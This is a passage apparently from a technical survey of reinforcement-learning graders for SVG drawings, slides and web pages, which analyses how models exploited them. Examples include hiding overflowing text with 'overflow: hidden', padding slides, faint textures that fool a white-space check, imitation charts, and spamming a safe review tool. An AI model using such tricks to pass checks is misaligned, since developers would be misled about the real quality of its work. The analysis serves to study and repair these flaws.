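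They conclude that visual evidence helps when the verifier is reliable and does harm when it isn't. That is plausible, but the experiment changed the task along with the verifier, using word matching for safety questions and a vision judge for charts. They also used the same model, Qwen3-VL-235B, as the vision judge and to detect hacking, so a policy that had learned to satisfy the judge would have appeared to hack less in the evaluation. A stronger test would use both verifiers on the same charts and have people check the evidence.

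## One drawing prompt as a training environment and as a test of released models

The pelican on a bicycle that earlier sections used as an example comes from the programmer and blogger Simon Willison. In October 2024 he gave 16 language models the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". He chose it because he likes pelicans and doubted that any SVG files of the scene existed yet for models to train on (Willison, 2024, *Pelicans on a bicycle*). The early results were crude. One Claude 3.5 Sonnet drawing had two circles joined by a triangle, a grey oval for the bird's body and a beak like a yellow banana.

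The prompt started as a joke about how hard it is to compare models, but it had some practical appeal. In a 2025 talk, *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, Willison counted 30 significant releases in six months and said that leaderboard numbers had become unsatisfying, whereas anyone can judge a drawing by eye. The task also requires planning, because the model has to place the wheels, frame and pedals and then fit a bird onto them, all by writing coordinates without seeing the picture. For about a year, models that were better at other work also tended to draw better pelicans, which surprised Willison.

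By July 2026, Willison thought this connection had mostly gone. He pointed out in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (2026) that GLM-5.2, a successor to GLM-5, drew better pelicans than GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, although he did not consider it as good a model as Fable. Special training in drawing could explain this, but so could a change in what makes a model good. The prompt doesn't test whether a model can use tools reliably through a long conversation, which Willison now considers most important. If labs differ in how much they work on that, the best model may no longer draw the best pelicans, even if nobody trains on them.

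Willison still compares drawings within a family of models. *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra drew a better pelican at its lowest reasoning effort than GPT-5.6 Sol did at any level. The effort level can affect a drawing as much as the choice of model. *422 posts tagged “google”* (2026) includes two drawings, which Willison posted in November, by Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the cheapest model in its family. At high effort, the model used 5,311 tokens and drew a plain bird over a flat green strip. At the next level, it used 31,477 tokens and drew a beach scene with a fish in the bicycle's basket. Drawings also vary by chance, and Willison often shows only one for each setting. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, suspected that two drawings by one model could differ as much as drawings by two closely matched models.

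### The prompt as a training environment

Hugging Face's *Pelican SVG Environment* lets a model train on the prompt. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, offers it through OpenEnv, the catalogue of environments mentioned in the opening section. Its 30 tasks combine six animals (pelican, flamingo, capybara, axolotl, octopus and hedgehog) with five vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, tandem, scooter and skateboard). The grader has three layers and starts with the one that needs the least compute, so that hopeless attempts never reach the one that needs the most.

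The first layer is a gate that gives zero to anything other than an honest attempt at drawing. It rejects code that breaks off halfway or doesn't render, and it blocks two effective cheats. The first is to embed an ordinary photograph in the SVG file, encoded as text inside an image element. A vision judge would score the result highly because it looks completely convincing, and the cheat is visible only in the source code. The second is to write the answer across the canvas, as Rodriguez and colleagues' models did when CLIP graded their drawings. To prevent this, the gate forbids certain words for each task. For example, a drawing of an axolotl on a scooter may not contain the word "salamander".

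The second layer applies seven geometric checks to the shapes in the file. Hugging Face intended them for arithmetic that a vision judge might get wrong, not for identifying the animal. They can't distinguish a pelican from a capybara, and a drawing of two equal circles, a bar and a blob is enough for a perfect score on these checks.

| Geometric check | How the four shapes pass |
|---|---|
| The number of wheels is right | There are two circles |
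| The wheels are similar in size | The circles are equal |
| The wheels are level | The circles are at the same height |
| The wheels are a sensible distance apart | The circles have a gap between them |
| Something connects the wheels | The bar crosses the gap |
| There is a rider | The blob is above the axles |
| The rider is in proportion to the vehicle | The blob is of moderate size |

The vision judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B by default, is the third layer. It first describes the picture without knowing what the task was. This matters because a leading question can produce the wrong answer. When Hugging Face asked the judge whether one drawing showed a pelican riding a bicycle, it said yes, but when asked simply to describe the same drawing, it called it a cartoon duck. The judge then answers yes-or-no questions about features such as a throat pouch, a frame joining the wheels, and handlebars.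 Hugging Face chose these over a rating from 0 to 10 because overall ratings tend to drift. If the judge decides that the animal isn't riding the vehicle, the drawing loses 75% of its judged score. The total is

reward = 0.35 × geometry score + 0.65 × judged score

The four shapes would score 0.35 if the judge saw no animal or bicycle in them. A drawing that was perfect except that the pelican stood beside the bicycle would score 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.25, or about 0.51. If the developer turns the judge off, geometry is the whole reward and the four shapes score 1. If the judge is on but fails to respond, its part of the reward stays at zero, because giving geometry the full weight in that case would reward a model for drawings that crash the judge.

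Hugging Face found two bugs in the geometric checks, and both penalised correct drawings that models had written in a less common way. The wheel detector started from the largest round shape, so when the rider's body was bigger than the wheels, it mistook the body for a wheel and discarded the real ones. The software also ignored the SVG command that lets a model define a wheel once and place copies of it. Fixing this second bug raised the geometry score of a capybara on a unicycle from 0.333 to 1. Overly narrow tests in SWE-benchVerified similarly reject correct code. Average scores didn't reveal either bug, but both were obvious from looking at the low-scoring drawings.

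The choice of judge has a large effect on the score. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave one drawing 0.639, while Qwen3-VL-30B gave it 0.875, a difference of about 0.15 in the total reward after weighting. A single judge is much more consistent, and eight repeat runs on one drawing gave identical scores. This makes the judge's scores easier to compare, but it also makes any consistent mistake easier for a model to exploit during training.

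### What a small model learned

Hugging Face ran GRPO four times for 80 steps each, using only the original pelican prompt. Three runs rewarded only geometry, and one also included the judge. The training reward rose in all four. Hugging Face then had each model produce 24 new drawings before and after training, and scored them with the judge included. The table shows the results for three runs with Qwen3-1.7B. Each starting score is the average of five separate measurements.

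| Result on 24 new drawings | Before training | After training on geometry alone (two runs) | After training with the judge (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry score | 0.374 | 0.619 and 0.643 | 0.321 |
| Judged score | 0.005 | 0.008 and 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Rejected by the gate | 3 to 13 | 1 and 2 | 11 |

Training on geometry alone clearly raised geometry scores. The starting scores had a standard deviation of 0.064, and both runs finished almost four standard deviations or more above the starting average. In the run Hugging Face describes in more detail, the median geometry score rose from 0.43 to 0.71. If the seven checks count equally, that is a rise from three passed checks to five.

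Much of the gain came from learning to produce a usable file. The number of drawings with no detectable structure fell from nine to two. If the average starting score of 0.374 applies to this run, the other 15 drawings averaged about 0.60 before training. After training, the 22 drawings with some structure averaged about 0.68 to 0.70. By this rough calculation, about two thirds of the improvement came from fewer drawings scoring zero, and the rest came from better bicycles.

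The model didn't learn to draw a pelican. The judge did not find the animal to be riding the bicycle in any of the 48 drawings from before and after training. The best judged score fell from 0.045 to 0.028, and the word "bird" appeared in one of the judge's descriptions before training and in none afterwards. Hugging Face says the model converged on the figure of two circles, a bar and a blob. That slightly overstates the model's success, since the median drawing still scored below the maximum.

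As described in the opening section, a rising training score and a flat independent score are signs of overfitting to a grader. Hugging Face calls the geometric checks an insufficient proxy for the task and rejects the idea that the model subverted its objective. That distinction is reasonable here because the judge was off, so nothing in the reward depended on the bird, and the model improved at what the developers had chosen to reward. It also didn't give up a skill to score better, since it could hardly draw a pelican to begin with. By contrast, a coding model that edits tests against its instructions would be subverting its objective. But the distinction only concerns who is at fault, and anyone who used the geometry score to choose a model would be misled either way.

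The model was too weak for the judge to fix the proxy. Before training, only two of its 24 drawings received a judge score above zero. At that rate, about half of all groups of eight rollouts would contain no such drawing, and GRPO can't learn from a score that is the same for every rollout in a group. Even the best judge score, 0.045, adds only 0.03 to the reward, whereas passing one more geometric check adds 0.05 if the checks count equally. Hugging Face therefore advises developers to measure how often a judge scores an untrained model above zero before training with that judge.

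This explains why the model didn't learn to draw a bird, but not why its geometry also failed to improve. Hugging Face suggests that including the judge diluted the useful part of the reward by reducing its weight from 1 to 0.35. In standard GRPO, that reduction alone makes no difference when every judged score in a group is zero, because the rewards, their mean and their standard deviation all shrink by the same factor, which leaves the advantages unchanged. The weight would matter if the training software skipped the division by the standard deviation, as some versions do. Small judged scores could also have added noise, especially in groups where the geometry scores were tied. The run may also have been unlucky, and one failed run isn't enough to show that adding a judge prevents a small model from learning geometry.

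The strongest models have the opposite problem. Hugging Face scored 139 pelicans from seven leading models, and 136 received perfect geometry scores. The judge gave 138 of them a score above zero, and 47 earned full marks overall. The geometry score therefore gives these models almost nothing to learn from, although their bicycles are far from perfect. *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Castillo, 2026) separately tested leading models, and a vision judge reported a missing or disconnected part in two thirds of the bicycles. A model of intermediate ability would be more useful for testing whether training with the judge improves the drawings or only raises their scores.

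### Whether labs trained for the pelican

Willison's prompt became so well known that readers regularly accused labs of training for it. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, replied that they would get caught. If a model drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would try other animals on other vehicles, and much worse results would reveal what had happened. He added that the best pelicans still looked awful, so any such training was going badly. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI also denied it, writing that "we do not hill climb on svg art". (To hill climb is to adjust a model repeatedly to raise a particular score.)

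In a July 2026 discussion on Hacker News, Willison said he was sure that labs had collected plenty of bad pelican drawings along with the rest of the web, but he doubted that any lab had deliberately worked on the prompt. His critics tended to treat these two ideas as the same. One commenter offered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as a possible case of deliberate work. Willison had preferred its pelican to Claude Opus 4.7's, but when the commenter asked it for a sloth on a skateboard, the result was barely recognisable. Willison had said that this kind of gap would expose a lab, but a single drawing of each subject is too little evidence.

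Dylan Castillo ran a much more systematic test, combining eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat). Seven models drew each of the 48 combinations three times, making 1,008 drawings. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.7-Max, all set to the same reasoning effort. GPT-5.6 Luna rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action in each drawing from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings.

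The famous combination, a pelican riding a bicycle, ranked 42nd of 48. Pelicans came sixth of the eight animals, and bicycles fifth of the six vehicles. Fifth place overstates how well the bicycles did, because the last-place vehicle was "plane", which some models read as a flat surface, so they drew the animal standing on one.

A low rank doesn't rule out special training, because a pelican on a bicycle may be so hard to draw that it would have ranked even lower without it. Castillo therefore used a regression to separate a combination's difficulty from any special advantage a lab had with it. It treats each drawing's score as a sum:

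score = lab + combination + lab's pelican boost + lab's bicycle boost + lab's boost for the pair + error

The first term is the lab's general drawing ability. The second accounts for the difficulty of each of the 48 combinations separately. The pelican boost applies to a lab's drawings of pelicans on any vehicle, the bicycle boost to those of any animal on a bicycle, and the last boost only to those of pelicans on bicycles.

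Suppose the labs average 3.6 for a pelican on a bicycle. One lab generally scores 0.2 above average, scores a further 0.1 higher on pelicans, and has no special advantage with bicycles. The regression predicts a score of 3.6 + 0.2 + 0.1, or 3.9. If the lab's pelicans on bicycles average 4.2, the remaining 0.3 is its boost for the pair. A lab that had trained on that one picture should have a large positive boost.

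| Type of boost | Largest positive value | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Pelicans on any vehicle | +0.14 | at least 0.25 |
| Any animal on a bicycle | +0.27 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 0.022 |
| Pelican on a bicycle | +0.35 (GLM-5.2) | 0.12 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the lab has no real advantage. Researchers commonly treat a value below 0.05 as significant, and only Gemini's bicycle boost, at 0.022, is below it. But Castillo ran 21 tests, three for each of seven labs, so about one should fall below 0.05 by chance even if no lab has a real advantage. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one p-value as low as Gemini's would be about 37%. The usual adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.002. Gemini's result is not significant by that threshold.

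GLM-5.2's boost is more interesting because it applies to the exact pair of pelican and bicycle, and because Castillo had already noticed that the model's first pelican on a bicycle looked slightly better than its other drawings. But a p-value of 0.12 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to +0.8, so the boost could be zero or large. In *163 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”* (2026), Willison observes that GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 drew pelicans in a distinctive style that disappeared in GLM-5.3. If GLM-5.2 used that style for every subject, the regression would count it as general ability. Using it mainly for pelicans on bicycles would be more suspicious, but Willison compared only drawings of that subject, so his post doesn't show whether the model did this.

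### What the audit could miss

The study has only three drawings of the famous pair per lab, so the estimates are imprecise. Castillo's confidence intervals extend about 0.6 points on either side on average, and he warns that the test would miss smaller boosts. With intervals that wide, the test would detect even a true boost of 0.6 points only about half the time, and a boost would have to be nearly 0.9 points to be detected 80% of the time. The whole study cost about $80, so quadrupling the number of drawings to halve the intervals would be affordable.

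The regression also compares each lab only with the average lab. If all seven had trained equally hard on pelicans riding bicycles, the combination term would absorb the improvement, and no single lab would show a boost. The only evidence against special training would then be the pair's low rank, which depends on how hard the scene is to draw. Models released before October 2024 could help, since no lab had a reason to train them for the prompt. If the pair ranked much lower among those models' drawings than it does now, that would suggest labs had since trained for it. But the older drawings may be too crude to rank reliably.

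Castillo used one judge and didn't check whether it gave the same drawing the same score twice. Random errors in the scores would widen the intervals and make a real boost harder to find. A preference for one lab's style isn't a serious problem here, because it would raise all of that lab's scores and the regression would attribute the increase to the lab.

Castillo also looked for signs that models had memorised a particular picture. All 21 pelicans on bicycles face right, which is true of no other combination, but so do 81% of all drawings with bicycles and 78% of those with pelicans. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that photographs of bicycles usually show the right-hand side because the chain is there. Herons on bicycles face right in 19 of 21 drawings, and at that rate a set of 21 would all face right about one time in eight. The scenery in the pelican drawings isn't unusual either,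 since models also repeat details in less famous scenes. Every flamingo on a boat has a sun above it, and 38% of the cats on bicycles have a basket. This is evidence that models didn't copy one picture, but it doesn't rule out training with a vision judge, which could improve the drawings without making them all alike.

The larger gap in the audit is that it can't detect broader training, whether on animals on vehicles or on SVG as a whole. A lab that wanted better pelicans would probably train on many animals and vehicles, as another Hacker News commenter remarked, because a model trained on a single picture would be easy to expose. Hugging Face's environment also varies the animal and vehicle, and two of its animals and four of its vehicles are in Castillo's test. Training on all 30 of its tasks would probably raise scores across the test, and the gain would appear in the regression as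 general drawing ability. The audit therefore shows only that none of the seven models has a very large advantage specific to pelicans on bicycles.

Detecting whether a model was trained on animals riding vehicles requires drawings of other subjects. Tom Gally's *Pelican-bicycle alternatives* (2026), a website that Claude Fable 5.1 built, has thirty prompts for such drawings, including an octopus operating a pipe organ and a hedgehog playing an accordion. It displays the drawings without scoring them. Simple icons would differ even more from animals on vehicles. One Hacker News commenter asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for a cartoon knife to mark crimes on a map, and considered all the results quite bad. If models do draw elaborate pelicans but poor knives, their skill is narrower than the pelican drawings suggest, but someone would have to test many icons with the same judge to establish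 this.

### Whether Google trains on SVG

Castillo thinks it more plausible that labs train on SVG in general, and says that some, such as Google DeepMind, do so openly. Google's statements don't quite support the claim about Google DeepMind, because they describe what Gemini 3.1 Pro can do but not how Google trained it. *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, Google's February 2026 announcement of the model, advertises its ability to produce animated SVGs for websites from a written prompt. Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, promotes turning still SVGs into animations.

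Google clearly cares about these drawings. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) describes a video posted by Jeff Dean, who leads work on Gemini. It shows an animated pelican on a bicycle, followed by a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car, an ostrich on roller skates, a turtle on a skateboard and a dachshund driving a limousine. If Google did train for the pelican, it evidently covered a wide range of animals and vehicles, and Castillo's test can't detect training that broad. Willison suspected this in July. In the autumn he went further and said Google was the only lab whose staff he knew had invested in SVG specifically, but he didn't say how he knew.

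Google openly promotes its models' SVG drawings and probably worked to improve them. It is reasonable to guess that it trained the models on SVG tasks, by reinforcement learning or otherwise, but Google has not confirmed this. A company can also advertise an ability that it noticed only after training. A Hacker News commenter suspected that Google had overtrained Gemini 3.1 Pro in an SVG environment, because its animated drawings had improved greatly and little else about it seemed impressive. But Google reported that the model scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar logic puzzles, which was more than double Gemini 3 Pro's score, so the model had improved at more than drawing.

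Training on SVG would not be overfitting if the resulting models were as good at the drawings people need as they were at the pelican. Developers use SVG for icons, diagrams and animations, and Chen and colleagues showed that training on one kind of caption can improve drawings of very different subjects. But such training would undermine the pelican prompt as a guide to a model's other abilities, because a lab could raise its model's ranking on the prompt without making it any better at writing software or using tools.

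McLaughlin's denial dates from November 2025, ten months before GPT-6 Astra's much better pelicans, so it isn't evidence of how OpenAI trained that model. Other labs' models have improved too. In *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*, Willison (2026) reports that leading models released in the second half of 2026 tend to be much better than their predecessors at visual reasoning and design, including 3D models. He had Gemini 4 Neon make an SVG poster about the kakapo, a flightless parrot, and thought the final result was good. In the first versions, some text didn't fit inside its boxes. The site where he ran the model doesn't render SVG, so the model couldn't see the problem until he sent it pictures of the faulty parts.

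## Slide generation: layout rules, their loopholes and the repairs

Once a browser has drawn a page, a program can measure whether text runs out of its box, as it does in Willison's kakapo poster. Many slide faults can be measured this way, because a slide has a fixed shape, usually 16:9, and bad layout is largely a matter of sizes and positions. A new slide has no target image, so the similarity rewards used for copying pictures and charts don't apply. Developers have written layout rules instead, and training has repeatedly produced bad slides that satisfy them.

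### GLM-5's three levels of rules

The GLM-5 team built a slide-generation environment alongside its software environments, in which the model writes slides as HTML. The team fine-tuned the model on example slides, then applied reinforcement learning with rewards at three levels.

At the first level, rules check the positions, spacing, colours and fonts in the markup, and whether any images are duplicated or invented. At the second level, a browser renders the slide and the grader measures each element's width, height and position. At the last level, the grader checks the finished image for features such as abnormal white space.

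The team later reused the reward functions to choose examples for further supervised training. It generated several versions of each slide deck and kept the best. If only a few slides in a deck were faulty, it excluded those from the training signal and kept the rest. This saves good material, but a loophole in the rules can let bad slides into the training data.

### Passing the measurement and spoiling the slide

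*GLM-5* describes two exploits, cutting off overlong content and manipulating the spacing, but says little about how they worked. Pan and colleagues, most of whom work at Zhipu AI, found similar exploits in AeSlides and published their formulas.

To measure a slide's proportions, they open it in a browser window 1,280 pixels wide and only 10 pixels high, then read how much height the page takes up. If x is the width divided by the height, and t is the target of 16/9, the reward is

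R = exp(−16 × (log(x/t))² − 64 × max(−log(x/t) − 0.04, 0)²)

The second term adds a penalty for slides that are too tall, the more common fault. Suppose a slide's text needs 900 pixels of height instead of 720. The ratio is 1.42 and the reward is about 0.05. The model could shorten the text or arrange it in two columns. It could also put the text in a box 720 pixels high and add `overflow: hidden`, which hides whatever doesn't fit. The page would then measure exactly 16:9 and earn a reward of 1, but the bottom fifth of the content would be missing.

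Spacing can also hide the opposite problem, too little content. Three short lines might need only 300 pixels of height, but extra padding or a `min-height` setting stretches the page to 720. The slide then has the right proportions but is mostly empty.

The white-space measurement in AeSlides, which should catch this, had its own loophole. It treats a point as empty if brightness in the surrounding 201-by-151-pixel area has a standard deviation below 2.5 levels. A faint pattern that alternates between three levels above and three below the average has a standard deviation of 3, so the grader counts the area as content. During training, the model began adding textured backgrounds and background images.

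The GLM-5 team responded by changing the renderer so that its measurements reflected the real layout. Pan and colleagues' software removes `min-height` and `overflow: hidden` before measuring a slide's proportions, so the truncated slide measures 900 pixels again and its reward falls back to 0.05. Before measuring white space, the software removes background images and blurs the picture slightly to smooth out fine textures.

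They corrected the measurement rather than penalising the exploits because penalties made the model quickly abandon any design that risked an error, which left its slides less varied. The correction removes the benefit of the trick without penalising the code itself, so the model can still use `overflow: hidden` to crop a photograph.

Each repair covers only the exploits it was written for. In AeSlides, shrinking the text until it fits would still satisfy the measurement of proportions, and none of the four measurements checks whether the text is legible.

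### What GLM-5's results can show

The share of GLM-5's slides that strictly complied with the 16:9 format rose from 40% to 92%, and far fewer pages overflowed. Training rewarded compliance directly, so the increase shows that the model learned the rule but is weaker evidence that the slides improved.

Human raters preferred GLM-5's slides to GLM-4.5's in 67.5% of comparisons overall. The win rates were 65% for visual appeal, 60% for content and 57.5% for layout. These figures don't isolate the effect of the slide training, because GLM-5 is also larger (744 billion parameters to GLM-4.5's 355 billion) and its training differed in many other ways. Those differences probably improved the content more than the rules about spacing did. Comparing GLM-5 before and after slide training would show the effect of that training.

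Layout had the lowest win rate, even though it was the main target of the rules. All four percentages are multiples of 2.5, as they would be if the raters had made 40 comparisons. With 40 comparisons, 57.5% would be 23 wins, which could easily be due to chance.

### Layout measurements against vision judges

Pan and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment. They trained the same model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to write the next slide in a partly finished deck, using different rewards. Training took one pass through 5,704 prompts, with eight attempts at each.

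One version added the four layout rewards together. In GRPO, the reward that varies most within a group then dominates the advantage. If one reward has a standard deviation of 0.3 and three unrelated rewards have 0.1 each, the first gets three times the weight of any other. The full method normalises each reward separately before adding them.

In the table, lower is better for empty space, collisions and imbalance. The human scores are layout ratings from annotators with slide design experience.

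| Model | Within 5% of 16:9 | Empty space | Collisions | Imbalance | GPT-5-mini's score | GPT-5.2's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash before this training | 36% | 0.059 | 0.126 | 1.545 | 4.65 | 3.99 | 3.31 |
| Trained on GPT-5-mini's scores for the rendered slide | 45% | 0.049 | 0.106 | 1.472 | 4.75 | 4.03 | 3.35 |
| Trained on layout measurements, simply added | 75% | 0.032 | 0.087 | 1.071 | 4.73 | 4.04 | 3.44 |
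| Trained on layout measurements, full method | 85% | 0.033 | 0.072 | 1.111 | 4.77 | 4.06 | 3.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 0.034 | 0.097 | 1.319 | 4.54 | 4.12 | 3.44 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26% | 0.039 | 0.254 | 1.322 | 4.45 | 4.15 | 3.08 |

The full method raised the human score by 0.25 points, a modest but statistically significant gain. This is much better evidence than GLM-5's win rates, because the starting model was the same and the raters used their own judgment instead of the training measurements. The small lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 was significant by one statistical test but not by another.

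The vision judges' scores were a poor match for human preferences. GPT-5.2 gave its own slides the highest score in the table, although people gave them the lowest. Its scores for individual slides correlated with human scores at only about 0.22. Pan and colleagues also tried a system in which a vision model criticises each draft and the writer revises it, for up to ten rounds. The critic approved the slide after one round in about 70% of cases despite obvious faults, and the human score fell to 3.11.

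From these results, Pan and colleagues argue that exploits of explicit measurements are usually "diagnosable and correctable", whereas a judge's weaknesses are opaque. They think training exploited the judge because GPT-5-mini slightly preferred the model trained on its own scores to the one trained on a simple sum of the measurements, while GPT-5.2 and the human raters preferred the model trained on the sum. But GPT-5-mini's preference was only 0.025 points, and it scored the full method higher than either. The judge-trained model had also improved a little on every measure in the table. A weak training signal explains this better than an exploit does. GPT-5-mini gave all eight attempts the same score in about 30% of groups, so GRPO could learn nothing from those groups. With the full method, this happened in 0.14% of groups.

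GLM-5 supports part of the argument, because its developers could see that the code was cutting off text and could change the renderer. If a vision judge overrates cluttered slides, there is no equivalent line of code to correct. But truncation raised the reward, so somebody had to look at the slides to discover it. GLM-5 gives no rates for the exploits before and after the repair, and some of the same people worked on its slide generation and on AeSlides, so it isn't an independent test.

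*Learning to Present* (Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam, 2026) describes an exploit of the reward for tool calls. A 7-billion-parameter model had 14 tools to research, write and check a slide deck. One of them, `review_deck`, only reported on the deck. It always succeeded and earned a bonus of 0.01, while the tools that made slides could fail and incur a penalty. By training step 1,000, the model called `review_deck` on all 35 turns and made no slides.

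The problem was obvious in that log, but the training curve looked healthy. The average reward climbed from about −0.95 to about −0.1 as the model stopped risking failure. Quality peaked at 0.724 at step 200 and had fallen to zero by step 300. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam at first took the varied rewards around step 300 as a sign of healthy diversity.

### Slides that satisfy every rule

Slides can also be bad without exploiting a faulty measurement. When Pan and colleagues removed the penalty for drifting from the reference copy, the total reward rose to 3.89 out of 4, compared with 3.35 for the full method. The share of slides close to 16:9 reached 95%, and collisions and imbalance fell well below the figures in the table. But the model stopped producing the more varied designs it had learned earlier and repeated a few conservative templates.

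None of the rules concerned variety. GPT-5-mini gave these slides 4.72, close to the full method's 4.77, because it judged one slide at a time and couldn't detect that they all looked alike. Pan and colleagues considered adding a standard measure of diversity, but found that it tended to reward slides that ignored the instructions or clashed with the rest of the deck. They kept the drift penalty instead.

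*Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026), from Peking University and Alibaba, recommends the opposite. Its environment covers whole decks and adds a fifth measurement, for readable fonts. The training tasks imitate PresentBench, a public benchmark of slide generation, where removing the penalty gave equal or better layout scores. The team also tested the models on slide tasks from GDPVal, a benchmark of professional work. The table shows the results for Qwen-3.6-27B, with proportions out of 1 and the total out of 5.

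| Stage of training | Proportions, PresentBench | Total, PresentBench | Proportions, GDPVal | Total, GDPVal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before slide training | 0.99 | 3.81 | 0.93 | 3.26 |
| After supervised training | 1.00 | 4.14 | 0.70 | 3.35 |
| After reinforcement learning with the penalty | 0.99 | 4.15 | 0.75 | 3.62 |
| After reinforcement learning without the penalty | 1.00 | 4.20 | 0.58 | 3.37 |

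The version that scored highest on PresentBench was the worst at keeping GDPVal slides in the right proportions. Both benchmarks used the same grader, so this is a sign of overfitting to the distribution of tasks, although supervised training caused much of the damage. In a larger model, dropping the penalty did not cause this harm, but every trained version still had worse proportions on GDPVal than the untrained model. The paper's claim of consistent improvement on all five measurements therefore holds only for some tasks. None of the five would detect a collapse into templates.

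### Combining a vision judge with rules

*CogEvol* (August 2026) uses both kinds of grader. Its models write each slide as structured data, and the reward is

reward = 0.6 × judge's score + 0.4 × rule score

with both scores out of 5. The vision judge decides whether the slide teaches what the request asked for. The rules check how well the slide uses its space, whether elements collide, whether tables overflow, and the geometry of charts.

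The rules went through five versions during development, each closing a loophole the model had learned to exploit. In one case, the model avoided the chart rules by building imitation charts out of styled text, which the rules didn't recognise as charts, so the team added a penalty for them.

A bug in how the grader rescaled coordinates did more damage by weakening the rule score. The rule score then did little to restrain the judge's part of the reward, so the model improved its content at the expense of layout. At the worst point, the content score had risen by 0.46, the layout score had fallen by 0.31, and 45% of slides had severely broken layouts. Once the team fixed the bug, both scores could rise together.

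The team also tried using requests written by a single model to reduce noise. The eight attempts at each request became so alike that their scores converged, and within 200 steps the model being trained was worse than before reinforcement learning. Using requests in several styles solved the problem.

For the 27-billion-parameter model, slide training raised the layout score on CogEvol's own test from 69.7 to 77.5 out of 100, and the content score from 89.3 to 92.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored these slides and had also written some of the supervised training examples, so its scores may be biased towards the style of those examples. After further training on interactive pages, the released model averaged 83.7 on this test. Of the six commercial and open models tested for comparison, only Qwen3.8-Max matched that score. On PresentBench, however, the released model scored 50.5, behind three commercial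 models at 51.8 to 53.5. The two tests used different comparison models, but the contrast suggests that CogEvol's own test favours CogEvol.

### Why a new reward needs new baselines

Repairing a grader changes the scores it gives the same slides. The truncated slide described above would fall from 1 to 0.05. If a developer compared a model's score after the repair with an older model's score from before it, the difference would reflect the repair as well as the training. The CogEvol team therefore rescores every baseline whenever the reward changes.

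Correcting scores by a fixed amount wouldn't work, because a new reward doesn't lower all scores equally. The team gave the judge of its interactive pages stricter descriptions of each grade, then rescored the same 500 pages from each of two untrained models. These were the average scores out of 5.

| Quality judged | Qwen3.5-4B, old → new | Qwen3.8-27B, old → new | Gap between models, old → new |
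|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific correctness | 4.20 → 2.37 | 4.88 → 3.54 | 0.68 → 1.17 |
| Readability | 4.12 → 2.94 | 4.19 → 3.30 | 0.07 → 0.36 |
| Layout | 2.86 → 2.00 | 3.84 → 2.92 | 0.98 → 0.92 |

The old judge gave so many high scores that its readability scores barely differed between the two models. The new judge's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with a human's ranking of 128 pages, compared with 0.67 for the old judge.

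Changing the reward can reverse a conclusion. CogEvol reports that training the larger model on slides alone raised its score on interactive pages by 10.4 points, apparently under the old reward. Under the new reward, which tests more strictly whether a page works, the same stage lowered the score slightly, from 61.2 to 60.5. Comparing the score before slide training under the old reward, 73.2, with the score afterward under the new one would suggest a fall of nearly 13 points. The report still cites the 10.4-point gain as evidence that making slides and making interactive pages are closely related skills, despite its own rule against relying on old scores.

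Bugs in the test software can also distort results. CogEvol reports that one bug had been sending models a general template in place of the user's topic. After the fix, the apparent gain from two training runs on interactive pages fell from 11.6 points to 4.8. The team also rescored every baseline, but the final test of interactive pages still uses the same reward as training, so an undiscovered loophole would raise both the training and test scores.

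## Interactive web pages and games: functions improve while appearance declines

A slide mostly has to look right, but a web page or game also has to respond when someone clicks a button, fills in a form or steers a character. A screenshot doesn't show whether those interactions work. Some developers train models on screenshots, while others have a program use the page and grade what happens. In several experiments, training improved whichever of appearance or function the reward emphasised and made the other worse.

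### Training on screenshots

*ReLook*, the October 2025 method from the opening section, takes one screenshot when a page has loaded and two more at one-second intervals. A vision judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives all three along with the request and the code, and gives a single score. An invalid screenshot earns zero reward, which stops the judge from rewarding plausible code that doesn't run. Answers longer than 12,000 tokens also lose reward, and the deduction reaches 100% at 14,000.

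If every page that fails to render scores zero, a page with one fatal typo scores the same as an empty file, and a group in which no page renders teaches the model nothing. ReLook's model wrote enough pages that rendered from the start for this to be a minor problem, but a weaker model might not. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) instead uses graded penalties, from −5 for submitting nothing to −3.5 for a page that builds but doesn't render, so a model can learn from failing less badly. It also gives −4 when the environment crashes, which could penalise a model for a fault it didn't cause.

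ReLook also lets the model read the judge's comments and revise its page. At first, the team penalised revisions that scored worse than the previous version, and the model learned to revise less often. The team then dropped the penalty and accepted a revision only if it beat the best version so far, allowing up to ten tries.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not used in training, assigned the visual scores on 300 tasks from ArtifactsBench, a benchmark of interactive graphics and pages.

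| Version | Visual score (out of 100) | Unit tests passed, FullStack-Bench HTML tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.6 | 65.0% |
| Trained on screenshot scores, without revision | 24.9 | 63.3% |
| Full ReLook, judge removed after training | 25.4 | 67.5% |
| Full ReLook, judge still giving comments | 27.9 | not tested |

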